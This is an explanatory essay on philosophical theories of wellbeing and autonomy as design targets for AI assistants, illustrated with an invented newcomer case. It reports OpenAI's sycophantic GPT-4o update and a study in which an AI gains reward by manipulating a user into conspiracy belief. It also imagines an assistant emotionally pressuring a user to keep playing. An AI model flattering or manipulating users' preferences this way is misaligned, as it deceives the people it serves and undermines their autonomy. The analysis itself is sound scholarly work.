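# Choice-centered and relational conceptions of wellbeing as design targets for AI assistants

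## What it means to design an assistant for a person's wellbeing

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks when a person asks in ordinary language. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that they use it most often for practical guidance, writing and information. *Signals individual data*, OpenAI's running record of use, sorts messages into "asking" (the user wants information), "doing" (the user wants a task performed or a piece of work produced) and "expressing" (the user shares a view or a feeling and wants nothing back). Outside work, asking is the largest group. At work, people are more than twice as likely to want something done. Both findings cover only accounts that individuals manage, so they miss most use inside companies.

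Newer assistants also act for their users. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, and are now available to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, does much the same, is free for most purposes, and checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Some of the advertised tasks involve other people. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot can spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. Muse can recall which of the user's friends don't eat meat before inviting them to dinner.

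Designing an assistant for a person's wellbeing means deciding what good it should do her and building it to do that. Companies already describe their products in these terms. OpenAI, for example, writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that ChatGPT exists "to help you thrive in all the ways you want". The phrase joins thriving with getting what one wants, but a person may want things that don't help her thrive. On a choice-centered conception, an assistant serves a person's wellbeing by respecting, informing and widening her own choices. On a relational conception, her wellbeing consists partly in her relationships with other people, so judging the assistant requires looking at how it affects them. The capability approach falls between the two and defines wellbeing in terms of her real opportunities to do and be things of value. Each of these is a family of views, and most published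 designs borrow from more than one.

### Four accounts of what is good for a person

Philosophers use "wellbeing" more broadly than doctors do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to good for others or morally good. "Ultimately" excludes things that matter only as a means to something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example.

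*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and researchers at AI companies, sorts theories of wellbeing into four families: pleasure, desire satisfaction, objective lists and perfectionism. The older and more common division, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984, has three, with perfectionism as one explanation of what belongs on an objective list. Philosophers dispute that division (*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* has a section against it), but the number of families makes little difference to the design of assistants.

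Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If a man who can't sleep talks to an assistant at two in the morning and feels calmer, a hedonist would count the calm as the benefit. It wouldn't matter that no human supplied it, unless that led to more pain later. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you were plugged in without knowing it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. Hedonists can answer that this intuition itself promotes pleasure, since people who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it. The debate is unresolved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism because of the machine alone.

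On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If she tells her agent to cancel a gym membership and it does, she is better off because she got what she wanted. Parfit shows why this needs refining with the example of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it would satisfy thousands of desires, yet nobody has a reason to start. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and others count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. The difference matters for any product that people use out of habit. If someone opens her assistant each morning because going without it has become unpleasant, each use counts as a benefit on a simple tally of satisfied desires. On a theory that gives priority to desires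 about her life as a whole, whether she benefits depends on whether she wants to live like that.

Desire theories owe much of their influence to economists, who could observe people's choices but not their feelings. AI developers similarly have many records of which answers people preferred but few of how their lives went afterwards.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If a user asks how to fill an empty weekend, an assistant built with friendship on its list might suggest calling someone as well as listing films. Critics often call this approach élitist because whoever writes the list presumes to judge that a contented recluse is missing something. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, in which friendship benefits a person only if she also wants or enjoys it.

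Perfectionists hold that a good life consists in developing and exercising characteristic human capacities, such as reasoning, courage or practical wisdom. If a student asks for the solution to a geometry problem, an assistant designed on this view might offer a hint instead, because on this view the student's own reasoning is worth more to her than the solution.

None of these theories determines how an assistant may behave. A person can believe that friendship is good for everyone and also that nobody should push anyone towards it. She then rejects paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. A designer can therefore accept a relational account of what is good for the user and still strictly limit, in the spirit of the choice-centered conception, what the assistant may do about it.

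### Part of wellbeing, or a means to it

A theory of wellbeing can treat autonomy and relationships as part of what makes a life good, or as means to something else that does. Autonomy here means running one's own life on one's own informed judgment. For a hedonist, friends matter because they bring pleasure and ease pain, whereas a list theorist can count friendship itself as a good. A desire theorist may value free choice because people usually know best what they want, while others put autonomy on the list as a good in its own right.

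Whether something is a means to wellbeing or a part of it matters when a substitute is available. An artificial companion might give a user all the comfort and cheer that a friend would have given her. She has lost nothing if friendship was only a means to comfort and cheer, but if it was part of her wellbeing, she has lost something even if she never misses it. The same applies to autonomy. If an agent correctly predicted all her choices and made them for her, she would lose something only if choosing mattered apart from its results.

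VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, assess a person's flourishing in six domains (happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security). They treat the first five, including relationships, as ends and financial security as a means. They see this as a reason for caution, because many of AI's benefits are instrumental while many of its threats concern things that are good in themselves. A hedonist would reject this division, since she would count most of those five ends as means. Autonomy is not one of the six domains, though it appears alongside good relations with others in a model by the psychologist Carol Ryff that VanderWeele and Teubner cite. The goods a designer tries to protect therefore depend a good deal on which account of wellbeing she adopts.

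### Targets and proxies

A design target is the outcome an assistant is meant to bring about for its user. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for that outcome during training or testing. Developers need proxies because they cannot wait ten years to learn whether someone's life went better. But a proxy can improve while the outcome stays the same or gets worse.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but a few expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway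 and began withdrawing it three days later. Because the update combined several changes, the effect of the clicks is hard to isolate, and OpenAI says only that they likely amplified the problem.

Time spent is a cruder proxy. Someone may stay for an hour because the help is good or because she finds it hard to stop. OpenAI rejects both time and clicks as measures of success and says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to what is useful. But people also come back to what they can no longer manage without, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

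Benchmark scores are results on a fixed set of test tasks. OpenAI's LifeVal, which Forlini describes, measures how well agents do tasks such as finding and booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. A high score is good evidence that the class gets booked, but the test doesn't measure whether the user goes or meets anyone there.

Part of the difficulty is that developers see only a small part of a person's life. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* points out that time on a site is easy to record, while the quality of a person's relationships is hard to infer from her use of one app. VanderWeele and Teubner use a better instrument, a twelve-item questionnaire with two items for each of their domains, and suggest using it in randomized trials of AI products. The results would still be a proxy, because reporting good friendships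 is not the same as having them, but the questionnaire at least covers the right part of life.

### From a target to a model

A target reaches a model by way of a written specification, training and evaluation.

The specification is a document describing how the model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for model behavior, usually set up to three months ahead of what current models do. The Model Spec contains hard rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults that users can change. It also commits OpenAI to optimizing answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does her no good. A specification of this kind covers the model's conduct. If the design target is an outcome in the user's life, such as keeping her friends, someone has to guess which conduct in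 a conversation would cause it.

In training, the model writes answers to prompts, and each answer receives ratings, called reward signals. Developers then adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings often come from a reward model, a second model trained on judgments of answers. Developers usually combine several signals, such as correctness, safety and how much users like the answer, and OpenAI notes that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. Training will not push the model towards a behavior in the specification unless some rating reflects that behavior.

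Developers can check the result with evaluations. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the suite they built for OpenAI, which has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a note on what compliance would look like. A language model scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are simple, few for so broad a document, and not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The conversations are also too short to show a change that builds up over months of use.

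Models can also fall short of their specifications because training lags behind the specifications' text or accidentally teaches the wrong behavior. According to OpenAI, a model sometimes gives the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behaves differently in new situations.

### The newcomer case

In an invented case, a junior programmer moves to a new city and spends a year asking an AI assistant questions she would once have put to colleagues, neighbours and an old friend, such as why a test keeps failing, which dentist is any good, and whether she was unfair to her brother on the phone. She makes every request freely, without any pressure, and every answer is good. At the end of the year she rates the assistant 9 out of 10. She also sees friends half as often as before and can no longer find and fix faults in a program without help.

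She would look like a success on the company's charts because she is satisfied, keeps coming back, and gets her tasks done. The charts would not include her evenings or her unaided debugging, since both take place away from the assistant. Unlike GPT-4o in April 2025, the assistant has no obvious defect for an engineer to fix. It does not flatter her or use tricks to hold her attention. People can agree on everything the assistant wrote and still disagree about this case.

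They may still want to know more about her. Most people socialize less after moving to a new city, so the move may explain some of the missing evenings. It is also unclear whether she minds. She may have weighed the loss and decided she preferred the finished work and the free time, or the habit may have formed gradually, as one good answer followed another, without her deciding anything.

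## The choice-centered conception

People can mean several things when they say an assistant should respect its user's choices. In the newcomer's case, they might look at how many options she has, whether she gets what she wants, whether she approves of wanting it, or how she came to want it. These criteria can lead to different answers even in small matters.

### Four versions

Suppose an agent orders a man's dinner every evening. On the options version of the choice-centered conception, the agent serves him by giving him more to choose from, such as forty restaurants instead of four. On the preference version, it serves him by getting him the dinner he prefers, and restaurants he never uses add nothing. On the endorsement version, he also has to approve of the preference. If he asks for fried chicken every night but wishes he didn't want it, getting it does him little good. On the history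 version, it matters how the preference arose, for example whether he likes the chicken shop only because the agent has listed it first for six months.

John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the action are one's own. Having options and satisfying preferences are mostly matters of freedom. Autonomy depends on whether people endorse their desires and how they acquired them. An AI agent that instantly buys whatever a compulsive shopper asks for makes him freer to act without increasing his autonomy.

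The endorsement version goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who held that a person acts freely when she wants something and also wants that desire to move her to act. A smoker who craves a cigarette but doesn't want to act on the craving does not meet this condition. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin at first held that autonomous people must identify with their desires, but he later dropped this requirement, partly because "identify" is ambiguous. If it means acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with his addiction. If it means approving of the desire, people are not autonomous with respect to faults that are plainly their own. Dworkin's revised view instead requires the capacity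 to ask whether one identifies with one's desires.

One objection to both accounts is that manipulation can corrupt reflection as easily as desire. If a person's approval of a desire needs checking, so does her approval of that approval, and so on without end. Christman and Alfred Mele respond by looking at her history. In Christman's 1991 version, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that nothing was disabling her reflection. The man with the chicken shop might be annoyed to learn how the agent had ordered his list. If so, the preference isn't fully his, even if he enjoys the chicken. But nobody can observe what he would have done if he had been paying attention.

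### Why counting options is a poor measure of freedom

The options version looks the easiest to measure. But Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible assumptions leave only one way of measuring it, which they called naive. Take a finite collection of options and compare sets of them by how much freedom each set offers, in a consistent (transitive) ranking. The assumptions are:

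1. Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

These assumptions imply that one set offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it has at least as many members. For example, {a, b} ties with {c, d}, whatever the letters stand for, because both tie with {b, c}. By the first assumption, {a} ties with {c}, and adding b to both makes {a, b} tie with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. The same steps show that all sets of equal size tie, and the second and third assumptions imply that larger sets offer more freedom.

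Suppose an assistant can offer someone one of two lists of options for Saturday evening. One contains three similar crime films, and the other contains dinner with an old friend and a climbing class. If we measure freedom by the number of options, the films offer more freedom, and a fourth film would increase it further. A developer using this measure could improve an assistant's results by having it write twenty nearly identical drafts of every email.

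The third assumption causes much of the trouble. If having only a film to choose ties with having only dinner, the two must still tie after a second film is added to each, even though one set now has two films and the other has a film and a dinner. The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first assumption too, because he thought it absurd that being allowed only to walk home should give him as much freedom as being allowed only to hop home on one leg.

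*Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan 2012) surveys several repairs to the measure. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu sorted similar options into groups and counted the groups, so the films count as one option and the dinner and the class as two. Another proposal treats options as points in space and counts a new one only if it lies outside the existing range. A third judges a set by the option the person most prefers, but then the other options add nothing and the measure becomes the preference version.

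The economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden tried counting an option only if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else in the set. They found that this conflicts with the first assumption. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hopping} increases freedom, while adding hopping to {walking} changes nothing. So {walking} offers more freedom than {hopping}, but under the first assumption they offer the same amount.

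Any useful measure of a person's options needs a judgment about which options are worth having or which ones differ in ways that matter, so the options version can't avoid questions about what is good for people just by counting. It also usually treats an option as something a person can have by choosing it. That is true of watching a film, but having dinner with a friend also depends on the friend agreeing.

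### The argument for leaving choices to the user

The argument for the choice-centered conception has three main premises. People usually know best what is good for them. They reasonably disagree about what a good life is. And a provider that steered a billion users would hold dangerous power. An assistant should therefore serve its user's own choices instead of its provider's idea of what is good for her.

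John Stuart Mill defended the first premise in *On Liberty*, on the grounds that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do. The outsiders he had in mind were neighbours and officials, who had not read years of a person's private conversations, as an assistant may have. An assistant also knows more than most users about drug interactions or tenancy law. People also make predictable mistakes, such as choosing differently when only the wording of the options changes. Mill's premise is more plausible for ends than for means. A user can be wrong about which mortgage is cheaper and still be the best judge of whether she wants to own a house.

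There is also some evidence that outsiders steer badly. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, discusses nudges, which influence behavior by changing how choices appear without removing any of them. The standard example is enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Koralus cites research on warning labels for sugary drinks, which had only a small effect on the people they were meant to help, those with self-control problems, and a stronger effect on people without such problems, who disliked the labels. Cass Sunstein, one of the main defenders of nudges, suggests that AI could solve this by tailoring nudges to each person. If he is right, Mill's premise gets weaker as assistants learn more about their users.

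Mill also had an argument that does not depend on people choosing well. He compared human nature to a tree that has to grow from its own inward forces. The Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* uses the comparison to argue that if someone else made all the right choices for a person, her life might be pleasant but she would not be flourishing. Scaltsas, in *Reconceiving ‘Wellbeing’ in AI Governance*, makes a similar point from Aristotle, for whom choice is part of wellbeing. An AI that decided what was good for everyone could provide health care, work and housing, but Scaltsas would call the result "social prosperity" rather than wellbeing. A hedonist would disagree. Someone who accepts the argument need not apply it to every decision, since letting an agent pick a train has little effect on a person's character. The Cosmos Institute distinguishes tools that extend a person's deliberation,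 such as a map, from a chatbot that decides for her.

The premise about disagreement is also partly true. Some people want a house full of relatives and others want a quiet flat, and there may be no fact about which is better. But such disagreement justifies silence only on the questions people dispute, and few would deny that losing every friend against one's will is harmful.

An assistant cannot easily stay neutral either. Sunstein argues that nudging is inevitable because every choice comes in some frame. Koralus replies that people make many choices the same way however the options are worded, and that frames can arise without anyone designing them, as many old cities did. His reply works better for everyday life than for assistants. A company trained the assistant, and that training affects whether it answers a bored user's question by mentioning a film or a friend. The company can decline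 to favour one conception of the good life, but it still has to decide what the assistant does by default.

Koralus is most concerned about the scale of AI nudging. People can complain together about a warning label that everyone sees, but they have no shared experience to object to when an assistant steers each of them differently. He also worries that people will learn less about what works. Scientists, firms and individuals find this out by trying different things, but if one provider filters a billion people's decisions through the same picture of the world, fewer of them will try the alternatives that would show the picture to be wrong. Criteria set centrally also attract people who want to exploit them, and agencies already sell services for getting clients mentioned in ChatGPT's answers. Koralus thinks that nudging on this scale could turn soft paternalism into "soft totalitarianism".

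He offers this as a warning, without measurements of an assistant having such effects. The danger is plausible, but even a company that aims only to satisfy people, with no theory of the good life, can steer them, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. The argument from scale is strongest against hidden steering by a dominant provider. It is weaker when users can see the setting and switch it off, or can choose among assistants with different outlooks.

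Koralus proposes an assistant that asks Socratic questions and leaves the judgment to the user. He thinks people need some help with decisions because modern life presents more choices than anyone can think through, and a person who faces them all unaided may lose the ability to act effectively.

The three premises are about who should decide, and they make a good case against covert or heavy-handed paternalism. They don't show that wellbeing consists in having one's choices respected, and someone with a relational view of wellbeing can accept all three. Only the argument from Mill's tree and Aristotle makes choosing part of the good life, and friendship could still be another part.

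### Preferences shaped by circumstances

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pointed out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Satisfying a preference that has been lowered to fit reduced circumstances, known as an adaptive preference, is weak evidence of wellbeing. For example, a widower in a remote village might talk to an assistant every evening and say that he no longer cares for visitors. On the preference version, an assistant that keeps him company is doing well. The endorsement version may give the same result, because he may sincerely approve of his way of life.

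Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, replies that endorsement counts only if a person's conditions don't effectively prevent her from reflecting. He doubts that the oppressed people in philosophers' usual examples meet this standard. His reply handles the worst cases, but the widower has plenty of time to reflect and may do it well. Some philosophers, including defenders of relational autonomy, make suitable social conditions part of autonomy. Autonomy is then no longer neutral between ways of life, so a woman who thinks carefully and then enters a strict convent might not count as autonomous.

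An assistant can also easily be too suspicious of such preferences. People adjust to loss in sensible ways, and the widower may have come to like quiet. An assistant can respect this possibility and still mention that a bus now runs to the lunch club on Thursdays. This doesn't override his choice, and if he could easily go but still prefers to stay at home, his preference is less likely to be merely adaptive.

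### Preferences shaped by the assistant

The problem gets harder when the assistant itself changes what its user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this with a mathematical model. Standard training methods assume a fixed reward function, which scores what the AI does. In their model, the scores depend on the person's state of mind, written θ, and the AI's actions can change θ. If the person judges each step as she is at that moment, the AI's total reward over H steps is

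Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1,

where s is the situation, a is the AI's action, and R_θₜ is the scoring rule that goes with her state of mind at step t.

In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later showing scores +100. After three showings the total is +100, so an AI planning three or more steps ahead scores highest by converting him. Bob ends up satisfied, so on the preference version, taken at face value, the AI has served him well.

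Relying on a user's original preferences, which seems the obvious solution for Bob, may not work for others. If a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he has unhealthy patterns of thought, it may encourage those patterns even after he would have begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
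|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Her final judgment | Any influence can pay if she approves in the end |
| Her initial judgment | It can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| The judgments she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and some unwanted influence remains |
| Hers at each moment, with a ban on changing her | Doing nothing is often the only permitted course |
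| Hers at the next step only | Influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, remains |
| One privileged judgment | Someone has to decide which one is correct |
| All her possible judgments, none of which may prefer inaction | Doing nothing may again be the only permitted course |

These toy examples use invented scores. They show which behavior each rule would reward in an AI, but they don't measure how often real assistants behave that way. There is a little evidence that real preferences shift. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also states in its title that such support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen.

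Defenders of the history version can say that preferences produced by the assistant don't count. This works in Bob's case, but teachers and therapists change people's preferences too, often for the better. A teacher who makes a reluctant pupil sit through an opera, and so gives him a lifelong pleasure, could have the same scores. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we may not be able to tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

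A more practical response is to protect the person's ability to change her mind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists conditions beyond getting an outcome one appears to want, including having meaningful options, understanding the consequences, and being able to refuse, leave, or revise one's goals. An agent can follow a person's stated goal faithfully while making that goal harder to revise. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) also observes that a user may keep the final say over whether to use something an AI has made without controlling the action it carries out.

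### Small choices that add up

A different difficulty is that the newcomer may never have chosen a year with half as many evenings among friends, even though she chose to make every request to the assistant. If she asks it ten questions a day, she makes about 3,650 requests in the year. Each one saves her a few minutes or spares her from interrupting somebody, and no single request noticeably affects whether she has friends.

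The Cosmos Institute argues that a whole environment of nudges may be hard to resist even if each nudge is easy to resist, as defenders of nudges often say. Koralus adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. If the newcomer hands over enough decisions, she may change the standards she later uses to judge whether to hand over more.

The best reply is that people can choose habits as well as single acts. She could decide to take her first question of the day to a colleague, and an assistant could help by pointing out when her habits conflict with what she has said she cares about. The Cosmos Institute recommends something like this. Such help would require the assistant to know about parts of her life that she may prefer to keep private, but she could also decide whether to share them.

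This reply is limited because she can't restore every option by herself. If everyone on her team now asks an assistant, the team may no longer have a habit of helping each other that she can return to. The programmers may all regret this result even if each of them chose thoughtfully.

### The case against preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI developers should stop treating a person's preferences as the thing an assistant must match. They begin with how researchers infer preferences from choices. A common formula sets the probability of a choice c in proportion to

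exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice (how good the person expects it to be for her) and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β rises she almost always takes the best. Suppose the newcomer asks the assistant instead of a colleague nine times out of ten. With β = 1, the formula implies that she values asking the assistant more by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. It gives the same answer whether the assistant explains things better or she is too shy to approach anyone.

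More detailed models of human error help, but they don't solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behavior alone can't rule out even the absurd hypothesis that a person is trying to get what she least wants. So researchers also have to make assumptions about what people are like.

Their deeper objection is that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from values and reasons, often for a particular occasion. Sometimes people have no settled preference at all. Someone choosing between a job abroad and one near her parents may think neither is better without thinking they are equal. Preferences also change over time and depend on other people, as when a parent wants what is good for a child. An assistant that serves someone for years therefore has no single, stable set of preferences to match. It could aim instead at the preferences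 that person would have if fully informed, but these may also change for reasons other than learning.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject preference data. They think a learned reward can work well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also point out that the people who rate answers for training are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Developers are therefore already training models towards these standards.

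The proposed standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it is unsure what the user values and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It puts the user's values ahead of passing requests when they conflict, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. Everyone with a stake should help settle the details, and different assistants can follow different standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear that a single system optimizing humanity's combined preferences would impose its creators' values.

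One can object that this only moves the disagreement, since people who can't agree on the good life may not agree on the good assistant either. But people can sometimes agree on what a job requires without agreeing on much else, as patients of different religions do about nurses. The criticism is strong against the preference version and much weaker against the choice-centered conception as a whole, because respect for the user's autonomy is part of the proposed ideal. The issue isn't settled in practice either. Li (2026) writes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment strategies still tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values.

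### What each version implies for the newcomer

The newcomer's year went well by a simple count of options, because the assistant gave her thousands of answers, fixes and suggestions, and she lost only a few things she used to be able to do. The result is less favourable if similar options are grouped, since a thousand ways of having the assistant repair a program may count as one option, the same as the lost option of repairing it herself. Whether she is freer overall then depends on how much weight the lost options deserve, which can't be determined by counting.

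On the preference version, the year was a success judging by her requests and her rating of 9 out of 10. But nobody asked her what she would have wanted in January if she had known how December would look, and by that standard the year might not have been a success.

The result of the endorsement version depends on whose account one uses. Dworkin asks whether she can question her habit, and nothing in the case suggests that she can't. Frankfurt asks whether she actually endorses it. If she weighed the loss and accepted it, she does. If the habit formed without her thinking about it, she hasn't endorsed it yet, however good the assistant's answers are.

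On Christman's history version, one would ask whether she would have resisted the change had she noticed it happening in, say, March. There was no deception or pressure, which counts in the assistant's favour. But by December, when she answers, her standards may have shifted along with her habits. It would help to have asked her in January which friendships and skills she wanted to keep, and to ask again during the year, while allowing her to change her mind.

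If she looks back clearly on the year, approves of it, and would have approved at every stage, the endorsement and history versions give no reason to call it bad for her. Her old friend may miss their phone calls, but on these versions that affects her wellbeing only if she cares about it.

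## The relational conception

Someone with a relational view of wellbeing would count those missed phone calls as a loss for the newcomer as well as for her friend, whether or not she minds. People who hold such views may be making any of four claims, which they often run together:

- Relationships with other people make lives go better, for instance by improving health and mood.
- Relationships are part of what a good life consists of, apart from their effects.
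- People need relationships in order to be autonomous.
- The bond between a user and her assistant must itself be a good one.

Suppose a retired teacher who has played cards with three neighbours every Thursday for years starts playing against an assistant instead. Even if she stays just as cheerful and alert, she has lost something if the neighbours' company was part of her wellbeing and not only a means to it. The neighbours may also have told her she needn't sell her house to please her son, and without them she may find it harder to refuse him. How the assistant treats her is a separate matter. It might stop when she is tired, or it might tell her it missed her to get her to play another hand.

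Most of the evidence concerns the effects of relationships. VanderWeele and Teubner cite research linking social relationships to happiness, meaning and character. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, note that loneliness and isolation correlate strongly with mental and physical illness. This correlation doesn't establish that isolation causes illness, since illness also isolates people. Health studies also can't establish that relationships are part of wellbeing as well as a means to it.

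### Confucian, Ubuntu and care ethics

Philosophers in several traditions have made this stronger claim. According to the *Mencius* (3A4), a Confucian text from around 300 BC, people who have enough food, warm clothes and comfortable homes but no teaching are close to animals. The teaching they lack concerns five relationships. There should be affection between father and son, rightness between ruler and minister, distinction between husband and wife, precedence between old and young, and trust between friends.

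Each of these relationships has its own standard. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It holds that how a system ought to behave depends on the role it fills, just as a boss may give an employee orders but an employee may not give the boss orders. A designer can accept that roles carry different duties without adopting the ancient roles, several of which are unequal.

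Ubuntu is a southern African ethic often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, explains it this way in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999) and calls social harmony the greatest good. The Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti expressed a related idea in *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969): "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." On this view, relationships help make someone a person, rather than only improving the life of someone who would be complete without them. Because this is a claim about what people are, it doesn't tell a designer how many relationships a person needs.

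Care ethicists start from the fact that everyone begins life dependent on somebody. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) quotes Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher's definition of care as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. This definition is broad enough to include fixing a roof. Nel Noddings gives a narrower one in *Caring* (1984), where two people are in a caring relation only if one cares for the other and the other recognizes it. Both conditions matter for AI, because a user can feel cared for by an assistant that doesn't care for them.

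### Autonomy that depends on other people

Early feminist philosophers distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to glorify the self-made man who needs nobody. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) helped to rehabilitate autonomy without idealizing self-sufficiency. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Stoljar divides relational theories into causal and constitutive ones.

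On a causal theory, relationships help or hinder people in developing the abilities that autonomy requires. Annette Baier called people "second persons" because other people formed and cared for them before they could run their own lives. Jennifer Nedelsky held that people become autonomous through relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones rather than through isolation. Bad relationships can hinder autonomy, as when a girl learns at home that her opinions don't count.

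*Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) describes a constitutive theory as one on which autonomy consists at least partly in a person's social environment or standing. On such a theory, two people with identical minds can differ in autonomy. Marina Oshana imagines two women who decide by the same reasoning to be submissive housewives, but one lives in a society that gives her no way out. Oshana holds that the woman who could leave is more autonomous, because autonomy requires actual power over the important choices in one's life.

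Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife shows what divides these theorists. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She also seems entirely happy to defer, so she passes Frankfurt's test of endorsement. Some feminists conclude that the test is wrong. Andrea Westlund instead argues that such a woman may be autonomous if she can explain her commitment to other people, such as a friend, when they challenge it.

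A man could defer to an assistant in the same way, asking it what to wear, whom to see and which job to take, and sincerely thinking its judgment better than his own. A causal theorist would ask whether he still has friends who ask him to explain his choices. A constitutive theorist would also look at his circumstances. If his employer has cut all training and expects everyone to follow the assistant's advice, he lacks the power to do otherwise, and better advice wouldn't give him that power.

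### Why a private service can't supply friendship

A relational good exists only between people, so nobody can enjoy it alone. The standard example is friendship, and the argument that no service can supply it goes back in part to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he points out that a man who loves wine isn't its friend. The wine can't love him back, and it would be absurd for him to wish it well for its own sake. Friends wish each other well, and both know it. The full argument runs as follows:

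1. Friendship consists partly in two people caring about each other for the other's own sake, and knowing that they do.
2. A service can give its user comfort, advice or entertainment, but it can't give her another person's concern, because only that person can give it.
3. So a service can't supply friendship, however good it becomes.
4. Friendship is part of wellbeing.
5. So someone without friends lacks a part of wellbeing, whatever services she has.

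VanderWeele and Teubner illustrate the second premise with the example of a gift. Most people would rather have something their spouse chose thoughtfully than something an AI system selected without the spouse's knowledge, even if the AI's choice was just as good. The spouse's attention is part of what they value, and delegating the choice removes it.

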